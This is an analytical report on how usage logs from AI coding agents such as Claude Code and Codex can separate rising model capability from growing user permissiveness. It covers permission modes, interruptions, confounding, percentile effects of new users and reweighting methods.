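# Separating capability growth from user trust in agent usage logs

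## What agent usage logs record and what can make autonomy rise

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. The companies that run agents keep usage logs, also called telemetry, which record what users asked for, what the agent did and when a person stepped in. Researchers use these logs to measure exercised autonomy, which is how much an agent does in practice without human direction. Some of these measurements have risen quickly. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that the longest stretches of unbroken work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, nearly doubled in about three months.

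A rise of this kind can have several causes. The models may have gained capability, which is what a model can do reliably at a given task length, whoever is using it. Or users may have become more permissive, allowing more autonomy at the same burden (the failures, corrections and supervision a user bears per unit of delegated work). Other possible causes include a new default setting or a wave of new customers.

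### One coding task in the logs

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code and types "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's documentation. The model might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. A language model on its own can only produce text. The harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions, memory and permission checks, turns that text into actions.

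Organisations that use Claude Code can export its records to their own monitoring systems, and Anthropic documents each type of entry. The export records the time and length of each user request, but omits the wording unless someone turns on prompt logging. An identifier links the request to everything that happens until the next one. For each call to the model, the export records the model's name, the amount of text read and written, the duration and whether a faster output mode was on. For each completed tool call, it records the tool's name, its running time and whether it succeeded. Success means only that the command or edit went through, so an incorrect edit can still be recorded as a success.

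The permission mode determines which of the agent's actions need a person's approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access, while in auto mode a second model reviews actions in the person's place. When the developer answers a prompt, the log records whether the answer was a one-time yes, a "don't ask again" or a refusal. After a "don't ask again", matching actions go ahead without a prompt and are logged as "config". That label also covers actions allowed by company policy, actions allowed by the permission mode and actions the product treats as inherently safe. The entry does not show which of these applied, so an analyst who finds that nine actions in ten needed no prompt cannot tell from the entry alone whether the user, the employer or Anthropic made that choice.

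The labels also change between versions. Until version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some technical failures of the permission prompt as refusals by the user. It now records them under "config", so the number of recorded refusals could have dropped after the update even if users refused just as often.

A turn is the stretch of agent work between one human input and the agent's next stop. Suppose a developer notices halfway through a task that the agent is rewriting the tests instead of the faulty code. If the developer presses Escape, the agent stops and the turn ends. If the developer types a correction without pressing Escape, the agent reads it once its current tool calls finish and continues within the same turn. Only pressing Escape counts as an interruption, even when the correction and its timing are the same.

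The agent can also end the turn itself, by asking a question or finishing. Anthropic's autonomy study timed turns from when the agent started work until it stopped for any of these reasons. For the same study, Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by apparent motive. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to go on alone. An interruption is therefore weak evidence that a user has lost confidence in the agent.

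### Trust, reliance and what stays out of sight

Much of the checking happens after the turn, outside the log. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give agents and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 73.9% review the agent's changes by hand and 39.1% have another tool or agent check the work. Corrections typed into the product are also easy to miss. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, usually by sending a correction once the turn had ended. In an export that omits the text of prompts, such a correction looks like any other new request.

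Approvals are just as hard to interpret, because careful and automatic ones leave the same "accept" in the log. Among the respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they have grown less careful over time. A quick approval also doesn't necessarily mean that a developer is careless in general. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the generated code still often approve at least one type of action without a close look. Both surveys rely on self-reports from samples that do not represent all developers, but they are enough to show that the same log entry can reflect very different states of mind.

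Research on older kinds of automation distinguishes trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of studies of pilots, plant operators and drivers, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of handing over the work. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of switching the automation on also affect whether someone intends to use it, and a shortage of time can stop them even if they do. A developer with a deadline may approve every request from an agent she distrusts. Another may trust the agent completely and still answer its approval prompts because her employer requires it.

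Usage logs record only how much people rely on an agent. Permissiveness is the observable counterpart of trust, but even permissiveness must be partly inferred from the logs, because people also rely more on an agent when it becomes easier to use.

Lee and See note that people mostly learn what automation can do by relying on it, so reliance builds trust and trust leads to more reliance. Both are slow to change. In experiments with a simulated industrial process, an equation in which trust adjusts gradually to events accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. If users of coding agents behave similarly, an abrupt improvement in a model could produce a slow rise in autonomy, so a smooth curve would not rule out the model as the cause.

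### Autonomy as a design choice

The company that builds an agent also affects how independently it works. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can set it separately from capability. To show this, they keep the model, tools and working environment fixed and vary only the user's role. In their example, the agent is asked to research how people use generative AI. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who does the planning, and the agent suggests search queries. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and takes on some of the steps. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work while the user comments, and the user can pause the agent but not take over. At the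 two highest levels, the user is only an approver and then only an observer.

An agent can be capable without being autonomous, and the reverse. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while one that can only operate a calculator has a great deal if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that capability may influence autonomy, and an agent's design sets only its starting level of autonomy, since Claude Code's users can change its permission mode in the middle of a session. Still, autonomy can rise while capability stays the same, so a longer turn is not by itself evidence of a better model.

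### Seven possible causes

Autonomy can rise because the model improves. An agent that used to give up after two attempts at a bug can now trace it to a file it would never have opened before, and the turn continues until the tests pass.

A more permissive user produces much the same record with the old model. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. This practitioner sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions, which did not make the agent any more reliable.

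Users tend to become both more skilled and more permissive with experience, but the two changes are different. In Anthropic's sample of turns, 13% of the stops the agent initiated were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access. A user who learns to name the right file and supply the login in advance prevents those stops without becoming more permissive.

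The harness can change for all users at once. When Anthropic published its autonomy study in February 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and editor sessions start in auto mode unless a setting or restriction prevents it, and auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Users who never open the settings will see fewer approval prompts and probably longer turns. Where the agent runs matters in a similar way. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that running an agent inside a container, a walled-off part of the computer, makes full autonomy less risky because it limits the damage the agent can do.

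Output speed affects any measure that counts minutes. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as fast as the regular version, so a turn spent entirely generating text would take 20 minutes instead of 50. Slower output makes the same work take longer, which makes the agent look more independent.

A change in who uses an agent can shift average autonomy even if no individual user changes. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers report giving their agents varies much more between developers than between kinds of activity, which makes the mix of users especially important. That mix can change quickly when a product gains many new users. Claude Code's user base, for example, doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

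Finally, the tasks may get harder or longer. Anthropic suggested that its longest turns became shorter after mid-January partly because people had returned from the holidays and moved from open-ended hobby projects to tightly defined work. Someone who went from making small fixes at the office to building a whole game at home would have longer turns, even with the same model and settings.

### Four terms for sorting out causes

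These causes tend to occur together. Keen users adopt a new model early, and they are also more experienced and attempt bigger projects. Statisticians call this confounding, which happens when something else influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so a simple comparison leads us to credit the wrong cause. For example, streets full of open umbrellas have more car accidents because rain causes both.

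Identification concerns whether a given kind of data could answer a question, however much of it was collected. Two people who stand on a bathroom scale together can learn their combined weight very precisely by repeating the measurement, but they can't learn what either of them weighs until one steps off. Similarly, a chart of total autonomy over time can't separate capability growth from user trust, even with ten million more sessions.

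A natural experiment is an event outside people's control that changes one cause while leaving the others as unchanged as possible. If a power cut darkens one side of a street, comparing bedtimes on the two sides gives a fair idea of how electric light affects sleep, because nobody chose which side to live on based on the power cut. A model release or a change of default setting can serve as a natural experiment for studying agents, provided that little else changes at the same time.

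An instrument is a variable that changes one cause of an outcome and affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose a town wants to know whether swimming lessons make children fitter. Sporty children sign up more often, so simply comparing children who take lessons with those who don't would be misleading. If the town allots free places by lottery, winning a place makes a child more likely to take lessons and affects fitness in no other way. The difference in average fitness between winners and losers, divided by the difference in the share who took lessons, gives the average effect of lessons on the children who took them only because they won a place.

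### The question to answer

Separating capability from permissiveness requires distinguishing what a user delegates from the rule she uses to decide. Suppose a developer delegates a type of job only if she expects to redo at most one in ten. Her current model fails at a quarter of the jobs that take it an hour, so she delegates only shorter ones. When a new model fails at only a tenth, she starts delegating the hour-long jobs too. Her rule hasn't changed, so the rise in autonomy comes from the model's capability. If she had instead kept the old model and decided that redoing a quarter of the jobs was acceptable, the rise would have come from her permissiveness, but the log would contain hour-long turns in both cases.

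Separating capability growth from user trust means estimating how much exercised autonomy would have risen over a given period if only the model had changed, and how much it would have risen if only users' permissiveness had changed. In both cases, the users, skills, tasks, harness and output speed stay the same. No log contains either answer directly, because neither situation occurred.

The two amounts need not add up to the whole rise. In a hypothetical example, the longest turns grow from 20 minutes to 45. The new model alone might have raised them only to 28 minutes, because users would still have stopped it early. More permissive users alone might have raised them only to 24, because the old model would still have got stuck. Those separate effects, 8 minutes and 4 minutes, explain 12 of the 25 extra minutes. The other 13 came from the two changes happening together, so anyone estimating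 the split has to report those 13 minutes separately or state a rule for dividing them.

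## What the published studies of agent usage found

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell coding agents, have published the main studies of how people use them. Neither study estimates how much of the rise in autonomy came from better models and how much from more permissive users. But the companies measured different things in different groups of people, which narrows the possible explanations.

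Anthropic's autonomy study used logs of interactive Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish. It also used a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link them into sessions, so it had to classify each call separately.

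*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. It compared people on personal plans, people on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI staff. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. The researchers used automated classifiers to sort the messages and did not read them.

### How long agents run

Anthropic's best-known figure is the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed near 45 seconds over the same period, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

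Anthropic attributes the stable median to rapid growth in users, since new users give the agent less autonomy than established ones do. That is plausible, but the published chart combines both groups, so the median would look just as flat if established users had not changed their habits. Tracking the same accounts over time would show which explanation is right.

The longest turns grew smoothly across several model releases. Anthropic argued that capability alone would have produced sharp jumps, though this depends on how quickly users respond to a new model. It suggested that power users were also building trust, trying more ambitious tasks and benefiting from product improvements. The newsletter Latent Space described a rebound from the decline after mid-January that coincided with the release of Opus 4.6, so the later part of the series may follow model releases more closely than the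 earlier part.

Claude Code logs from a range of companies, collected by Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, provide a partial check on Anthropic's results. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median turn length of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. As in Anthropic's data, most turns are short and a few are very long. The medians also agree, but this means little because Jellyfish's formula counts even the shortest turn as one minute.

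The 94 minutes also include idle time. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that had been running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, and another that was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing. Such long stretches without human input are weak evidence of how much work anyone trusted the agent to do.

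Jellyfish concluded that Opus 4.7 increased how long agents can run. On its chart, the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 holds at around 70 to 100 minutes, while the line for Opus 4.7 starts lower, spikes above 150 and settles near 90 by late April. That final level is within the older model's range, so only the spike supports the conclusion, and early adopters trying out a new model could have caused it. Oddly, the line for Opus 4.7 begins in mid-March, but Anthropic released the model on 16 April. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), the company changed Claude Code's default reasoning level at the same time, which alone could lengthen or shorten turns.

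Johnston and colleagues added up the hours each user's Codex agents were active in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median among OpenAI's staff was 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, and had risen nearly 88% since 7 April. Over the observed period, the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25% among organisational users and 50% among individual users.

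A user can raise this total by running more agents at once, even if no single turn gets longer. In the week before 11 June, about 89% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least two agents at once, compared with about a third of users elsewhere. The 71 hours therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 45 minutes, and growth in the total could just as easily come from people learning to manage several agents as from agents becoming able to work for longer.

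### How much work people hand over

Johnston and colleagues also estimated the size of the tasks by having a small language model, gpt-5-mini, judge how long an experienced person would need to do what the user requested without AI. The sample was a random 0.1% of individual accounts, limited to users who allow OpenAI to train on their data. The share of active users in the sample who made at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

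These figures count what people asked Codex to do, whether or not it succeeded, so a request for a whole application counts the same even if the result is broken. People who send more requests also have more chances to cross the threshold. The paper notes that models improved and people gained experience in assigning tasks over the same months, but it does not estimate how much of the rise came from each.

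The mix of users also changed. Codex had more than five times as many weekly users on 1 June as on 1 January, so at least four in five of the June users had not been weekly users at the start of the year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that the number of individual users who are not developers grew 137-fold from August 2025 to early June 2026. During that period OpenAI also launched Codex apps for macOS and Windows and opened the product to people on its Free and Go plans. Casual newcomers may tend to make smaller requests, which would have hidden part of the rise among established users. But newcomers who want Codex to build an entire app could have pushed the figures up.

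The estimates of human time are rough. To test the classifier, Johnston and colleagues ran it on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. That is enough to tell easy problems from hard ones, but self-contained puzzles are unlike most office work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested a similar method on real work in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). An AI judge's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by staff members. With errors of that size, a request rated at one hour might take a person 20 minutes or three hours.

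Random errors of this kind would distort the levels more than the trend. Errors that changed over time would be worse. The classifier reads the conversation, so if newer models write longer plans and reports, it could rate an unchanged request as a bigger one. An improvement in the model would then look like an increase in the user's ambition. METR guarded against one version of this problem by telling its judge to count the time needed to arrive at a design, not the time needed to write all the agent's documentation.

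A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found a similar move towards larger tasks in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27%. Over the same period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and writing together grew from about 10% to 20%.

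The average estimated value rose 27%, but it rose 43% for building new things, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing it. Other kinds of work must have gained less, or the mix must have shifted towards lower-value work. The 27% combines changes in the tasks with changes in how common each type of task is.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's strongest evidence about users comes from comparing people with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their Claude Code sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

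Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. A beginner who approves every action can reject a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, counting approvals alone would overstate how much oversight people have given up. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more human input.

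Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign that trust accumulates steadily. But the sample contains only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more permissive from the start. Their later sessions also often used a newer model or a newer version of Claude Code. And since manual approval was the default, some of the rise may come from people finding a setting they had already wanted.

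The same difficulty affected Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026), a broader study of one week of Claude use in February 2026. Experienced users had more success than newer ones, and the gap remained after controls for task type, model and country, according to PPC Land. But Anthropic acknowledged, as The Decoder reported, that early adopters were probably more technically skilled to begin with, and that people who stay for a year have probably settled on tasks where Claude works well. The gap could therefore appear even if neither group had learned anything.

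Anthropic's expertise study has the most thorough controls. Claude rated each user's command of the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude tended to correct the other. Each prompt led to about five actions by the agent in novice sessions and about 12 in expert sessions. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was still associated with 9% more actions.

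Four steps of 9% compound to about 41%, whereas the raw gap between novices and experts is about 140%. More than half of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect differences in tasks, dates, occupations and models. The adjusted figure of 41% may be somewhat too low, because expertise may allow a person to attempt more valuable work. It also combines skill with permissiveness. An accountant who knows which rules a script must follow can write a better instruction, and she may also be more willing to let the agent carry on because she expects to catch its mistakes.

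The same study looked at who makes the decisions, which can't be determined from turn lengths or approvals. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept control of how the work was done, and about 16 when Claude took over the planning.

On the API, people were less involved in more complex work. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so an increase in task complexity could reduce human involvement even if nobody became more trusting. Claude classified the tool calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled a call as having human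 involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats the percentages as upper bounds. As with Claude Code, the data wouldn't show any later review.

### Differences between groups of users

The Codex study compares OpenAI's staff, organisational users and individual users. As of 11 June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) that OpenAI's staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The figure was 63.3% for organisational users and 16.5% for individuals. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on model capability, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. They attribute the large differences to context, such as access to the relevant files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and procedures for reviewing the agent's work.

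These differences between groups at one time are good evidence that something other than capability affects usage, but a better model could still explain much of the growth within every group. The gap between groups doesn't measure trust either, because OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and share tips with one another, and many work on projects close to the systems being developed.

OpenAI's internal usage is more informative about change over time. In January 2026, employees in legal and recruiting roles hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI's engineers had moved to Codex much earlier, so it was already good enough for a lot of work, though perhaps not yet for legal work. The rise coincided with an internal campaign that included training sessions. Codex's tools were also improving, so the campaign can't explain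 the whole rise, but usage can rise this abruptly without a new model.

Codex users can also extend the product with "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and software for a particular kind of task. The share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. A team that writes its reporting procedure as a skill can delegate the whole report with a single request, even though the model is the same and nobody has necessarily become more tolerant of mistakes.

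Some of the difference between products comes from their design. Johnston and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which researchers at Perplexity, an AI search company, compared two of its products on matched tasks. The more autonomous product did substantially more of the work for its users. Because the tasks were matched, they don't explain the gap, but the products differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which of those differences caused it.

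### The deployment overhang claim

Anthropic drew the broader conclusion that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in use. It based this partly on the smooth growth of the longest turns. If turns kept getting longer between releases, while the model stayed the same, the model had presumably been capable of longer turns all along. This reasoning assumes that the tasks and the product also stayed the same. If a team starts using Claude Code on a project with a slow test suite, its turns will get longer, but that does not show that the model had unused ability.

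The other evidence came from Anthropic's own employees. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged both the tasks' difficulty and whether they succeeded. The success rate may still have been low, but more success with less intervention is better evidence of capability growth than longer turns alone, because it suggests that people weren't just letting the agent fail for longer.

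These results are weaker evidence of an overhang than of progress. They show that the agent needed less help in December than in August, which better models, more skilled employees or improvements to Claude Code could explain. An overhang is a gap between what a given model could do and what people let it do, so measuring it would require giving the same model more autonomy in some sessions than in others and comparing the failures.

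Anthropic also pointed to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete much longer tasks, while warning that the figures are not directly comparable. Its case for an overhang is reasonable, but it does not establish how large the gap is or whether lack of trust is the main reason for it. Customers' permissions, the time needed to write a good request and the effort of checking the result could all limit autonomy.

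The study concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly create autonomy. Claude's behaviour supports this. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and these stops increased faster than human interruptions did as tasks grew more complex. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Asking more often shortens turns, but users who know that Claude will ask may feel safer leaving it alone.

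An outside study has come closer to isolating the model's effect. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an analysis of Claude Code conversations that METR designed to see how productivity gains vary between model generations. The analysis compares the time a task took with Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. The early results suggest that newer models save significantly more time. According to Anthropic's appendix to the report, the sample contained about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, a period chosen to span a model release. It covered only consumer accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

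METR had not finished its write-up when Anthropic published these results in August. Time saved is relevant to what the user gets from delegating, though it is not the same as autonomy. A short window around a release leaves less time for users' habits to change, but people who switch to a new model immediately may still use it for different tasks.

The table sets out what each comparison measures, what it keeps the same and which causes it leaves mixed together.

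| Study and comparison | What it observes | What it holds constant | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: turns over time | Length of interactive Claude Code turns | The product's name, though not its version | Model, users, skill, permissiveness, tasks, harness and speed |
| Anthropic: experience | Auto-approval and interruptions by number of past sessions | Sign-up after 19 September 2025 | Permissiveness, skill, tasks, model, harness and which users stay |
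| Anthropic: internal use | Success on the hardest tasks; interventions per session | Employer; broad level of difficulty for the success rate | Model, staff skill, permissiveness and harness |
| Anthropic: expertise | Agent actions per prompt | Kind and value of work, month, occupation and model family | Skill, permissiveness and finer differences between tasks |
| Johnston and colleagues: task size | Share of users with at least one large request | Individual accounts; method of estimating human time | Model, user mix, number of requests, skill and ambition |
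| Johnston and colleagues: groups | Use by individuals, organisations and OpenAI staff | Dates and product | Access, cost, training, skill, tasks and permissiveness |
| Jellyfish Research: models | Longest turns with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Model within each line of the chart | Early adopters, tasks, default reasoning level and idle time |
| Anthropic: METR's pilot analysis | Estimated time saved with different models | Product, type of account and a two-month window | Who switches model, their tasks and errors in the time estimates |

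## Choosing a measure and comparing like with like

An analyst who wants to separate capability from permissiveness first has to choose a measure of the autonomy that agents exercise. Usage logs offer several, but each can rise or fall while autonomy stays the same. The analyst then has to make sure that any comparison between months or groups involves similar people doing similar work.

### What moves each measure

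The table covers five common measures. A higher value usually suggests more autonomy, except for the interruption rate, where a lower value does.

| Measure | What can raise it with autonomy unchanged | What can lower it with autonomy unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length | Slow output, slow test suites, waiting for other programs | Faster models, several subagents working at once |
| Estimated human time of the task | Wordier requests, if the estimator mistakes length for difficulty | Splitting one job into several requests |
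| Share of actions that need no approval | More actions that never need approval, such as reading files | More actions that always need it |
| Interruption rate | Longer turns, closer watching | Users who have stopped watching |
| Actions per human input | Retries, loops and smaller steps | Scripts that combine many steps |

Like faster output, subagents can shorten turns by working on parts of a job at the same time. If the main agent splits a 40-minute job evenly among four subagents, the turn lasts little more than 10 minutes, although the user delegated just as much work. In the September 2026 release of *SWE-chat*, a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, Claude Code used a subagent in 48% of its sessions. Turn length also varies with the kind of work. Requests to write code led to turns nearly twice as long, on average, as requests to explain or test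 it.

The estimated human time of a task doesn't depend on how fast the agent runs, but people differ in speed as well. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) points out that human completion time mixes the difficulty of a task with the ability of the person doing it. (The same paper defines autonomy as the most complex task an agent can reliably complete without help. That is a definition of capability, so its autonomy levels are not comparable with measures from usage logs.)

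Some estimates of human time also depend on what the agent did. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on tasks that people gave to Computer, Perplexity's agent. One method assigned human minutes to each of the agent's tool calls, such as 5 minutes for a terminal command and 15 for a new file. The other asked a language model to estimate the time from the text of the request alone. The overall averages were fairly close, at 269 and 227 minutes, but for programming the first method implied that Computer cut the time 12-fold, and the second only about fivefold. If an agent runs the same failing command ten times, the first method counts 50 minutes of human work, while the second is unaffected because it uses only the request.

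The share of actions that need no approval can rise because an agent has become more careful. Suppose an agent reads ten files and makes five edits, and the product asks for approval only of the edits. Then 67% of its actions need no approval. If a newer model reads 20 files before making the same five edits, the share rises to 80%, but the person still approves every edit.

Longer turns are more likely to be interrupted because users have more time to interrupt them. If every user had the same small chance of interrupting in each minute, turns about 1.8 times as long would be enough to explain why experienced users in Anthropic's autonomy study interrupted 9% of turns and newer users 5%. Product features also affect interruption rates. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended when the agent had finished a plan and was about to carry it out, although that step made up only 0.1% of all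 tool calls. A user who stops the agent there may just be editing the plan.

For coding agents, actions per human input is probably the best starting point, because it doesn't depend on output speed or on guesses about human workers. But a few extreme sessions can distort the mean. In Anthropic's expertise study, Claude Code took around 10 actions per prompt on average, but about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100. It also makes sense to separate turns in which the agent took no action. Johnston and colleagues found that about 40% of Codex turns in one week of June 2026 used no external tool, so a median over all turns partly describes ordinary conversation. Action counts also don't measure the burden that the agent's autonomy places on the user, so an analyst needs a separate measure for that.

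### The trap in "at least one"

Johnston and colleagues measure task size by the share of users who made at least one large request in a month. This share rises when people send more requests, even if the requests don't get larger. If each request has a 5% chance of being large, someone who sends 10 requests has a 40% chance of making at least one large request, and someone who sends 30 has a 79% chance.

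In general, if every user sends n requests and each is large with probability q, then

share = 1 − (1 − q)^n

because (1 − q)^n is the chance that all n requests are small. If q stays fixed, the growth in n needed to explain a rise in the share is

(later n) ÷ (earlier n) = ln(1 − later share) ÷ ln(1 − earlier share)

The share of users who sent at least one request that would take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2% between December and May. For volume alone to explain that rise, users would have had to send ln(0.298) ÷ ln(0.646), or about 2.8 times, as many requests. The share for requests of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, which would have taken about 14 times as many. The same users sent both kinds of request, so a single growth rate would have to fit both rises, but 2.8 times as many requests would have raised the eight-hour share to only 5.7%. Under this formula,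 volume alone can't explain both rises, and the requests must have become larger.

The formula assumes that users are identical and that their requests are independent. The first assumption matters a great deal. Suppose 30% of users never ask for anything that would take a person an hour, and the other 70% are alike. Then the one-hour share can't exceed 70%, however many requests people send. A 15-fold increase in volume would raise it from 35.4% to 70.0%, and the eight-hour share from 2.1% to 25.7%. Both results almost exactly match what OpenAI observed. Fifteen times as many requests per person in five months would be extraordinary growth, so larger requests are still the more likely explanation, but the two shares alone can't rule out an increase in volume.

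Requests in the same conversation aren't independent either. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person at least an hour, because people usually start with the main job and then refine it. If a better model needed fewer corrections, people would send fewer of those small follow-ups, and the average request would get larger even if they delegated the same jobs.

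A simple safeguard is to compare the same number of requests from each user, for example the first ten of each month. Counting large jobs per user, with each follow-up grouped under its original job, would solve the second problem.

### How new users change the percentiles

In the invented figures below, new users give the agent shorter jobs than established users do, and nobody's behaviour changes.

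| Turn length | Share of established users' turns | Share of new users' turns |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 seconds | 40% | 70% |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 28% |
| 10 minutes | 9% | 1.9% |
| 30 minutes | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 60 minutes | 0.2% | 0% |

At first, all turns come from established users, who produce 100,000 a month. The median turn lasts 2 minutes and the 99.9th percentile is 60 minutes. Then new users add 200,000 turns. 30-second turns now make up 60% of the total, so the median falls to 30 seconds. Only 200 of the 300,000 turns last an hour, which is fewer than one in a thousand, so the 99.9th percentile falls to 30 minutes. Even if the established users' longest turns had grown from 60 minutes to 90, the 99.9th percentile would still be 30 minutes.

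New users can also raise the highest percentiles. Adding 150 three-hour turns to the original 100,000 leaves the median at 2 minutes but triples the 99.9th percentile to three hours. One user could add that many by running five agents every night for a month. Anthropic's logs contain far too many turns for one person to have this effect, but a small group of unusual users could produce the pattern Anthropic reported, in which the longest turns grew while the median barely moved.

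Public datasets have the same problem. Between April and September 2026, SWE-chat grew from 205 repositories (project folders) to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that users kept in their saved changes rose from 44% to 59%. Better models may have caused that increase, but the newer sessions also come from a different mix of projects and agents.

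Pooling datasets can create false trends. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The SpecStory sessions go back to September 2024 and were mostly in code editors. The SWE-chat sessions start in January 2026 and were on the command line. A trend line through the combined data would therefore show a move towards the command line in early 2026, even if no developer had switched.

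An average also depends on whether it gives equal weight to each person or to each unit of work. Among engineers at organisations outside OpenAI, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output across Codex and ChatGPT, but 88.3% of all the engineers' combined output. The engineers who used Codex used it heavily, so any average over output or turns mostly describes them.

### Reweighting to a fixed mix

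If the mix of users and tasks changes between periods, an analyst can correct for this by sorting them into groups, measuring each group separately and combining the results using the same weights in both periods. The next example, also invented, uses actions per prompt.

| Group | Share of prompts, January | Actions per prompt, January | Share of prompts, June | Actions per prompt, June |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
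| Established users, small fixes | 40% | 8 | 15% | 8 |
| Established users, large projects | 30% | 20 | 15% | 24 |
| New users, small fixes | 20% | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| New users, large projects | 10% | 10 | 20% | 12 |

With January's shares applied to both months, the average rises 13%, from 11.0 actions in January to 12.4 in June. With June's shares applied to both, it rises 12%, from 8.2 to 9.2. The plain average falls from 11.0 to 9.2 because the shares changed, which could be misread as the agent becoming less autonomous. The two adjusted increases are close here, but they can differ a lot when the groups change at different rates, so both are worth calculating.

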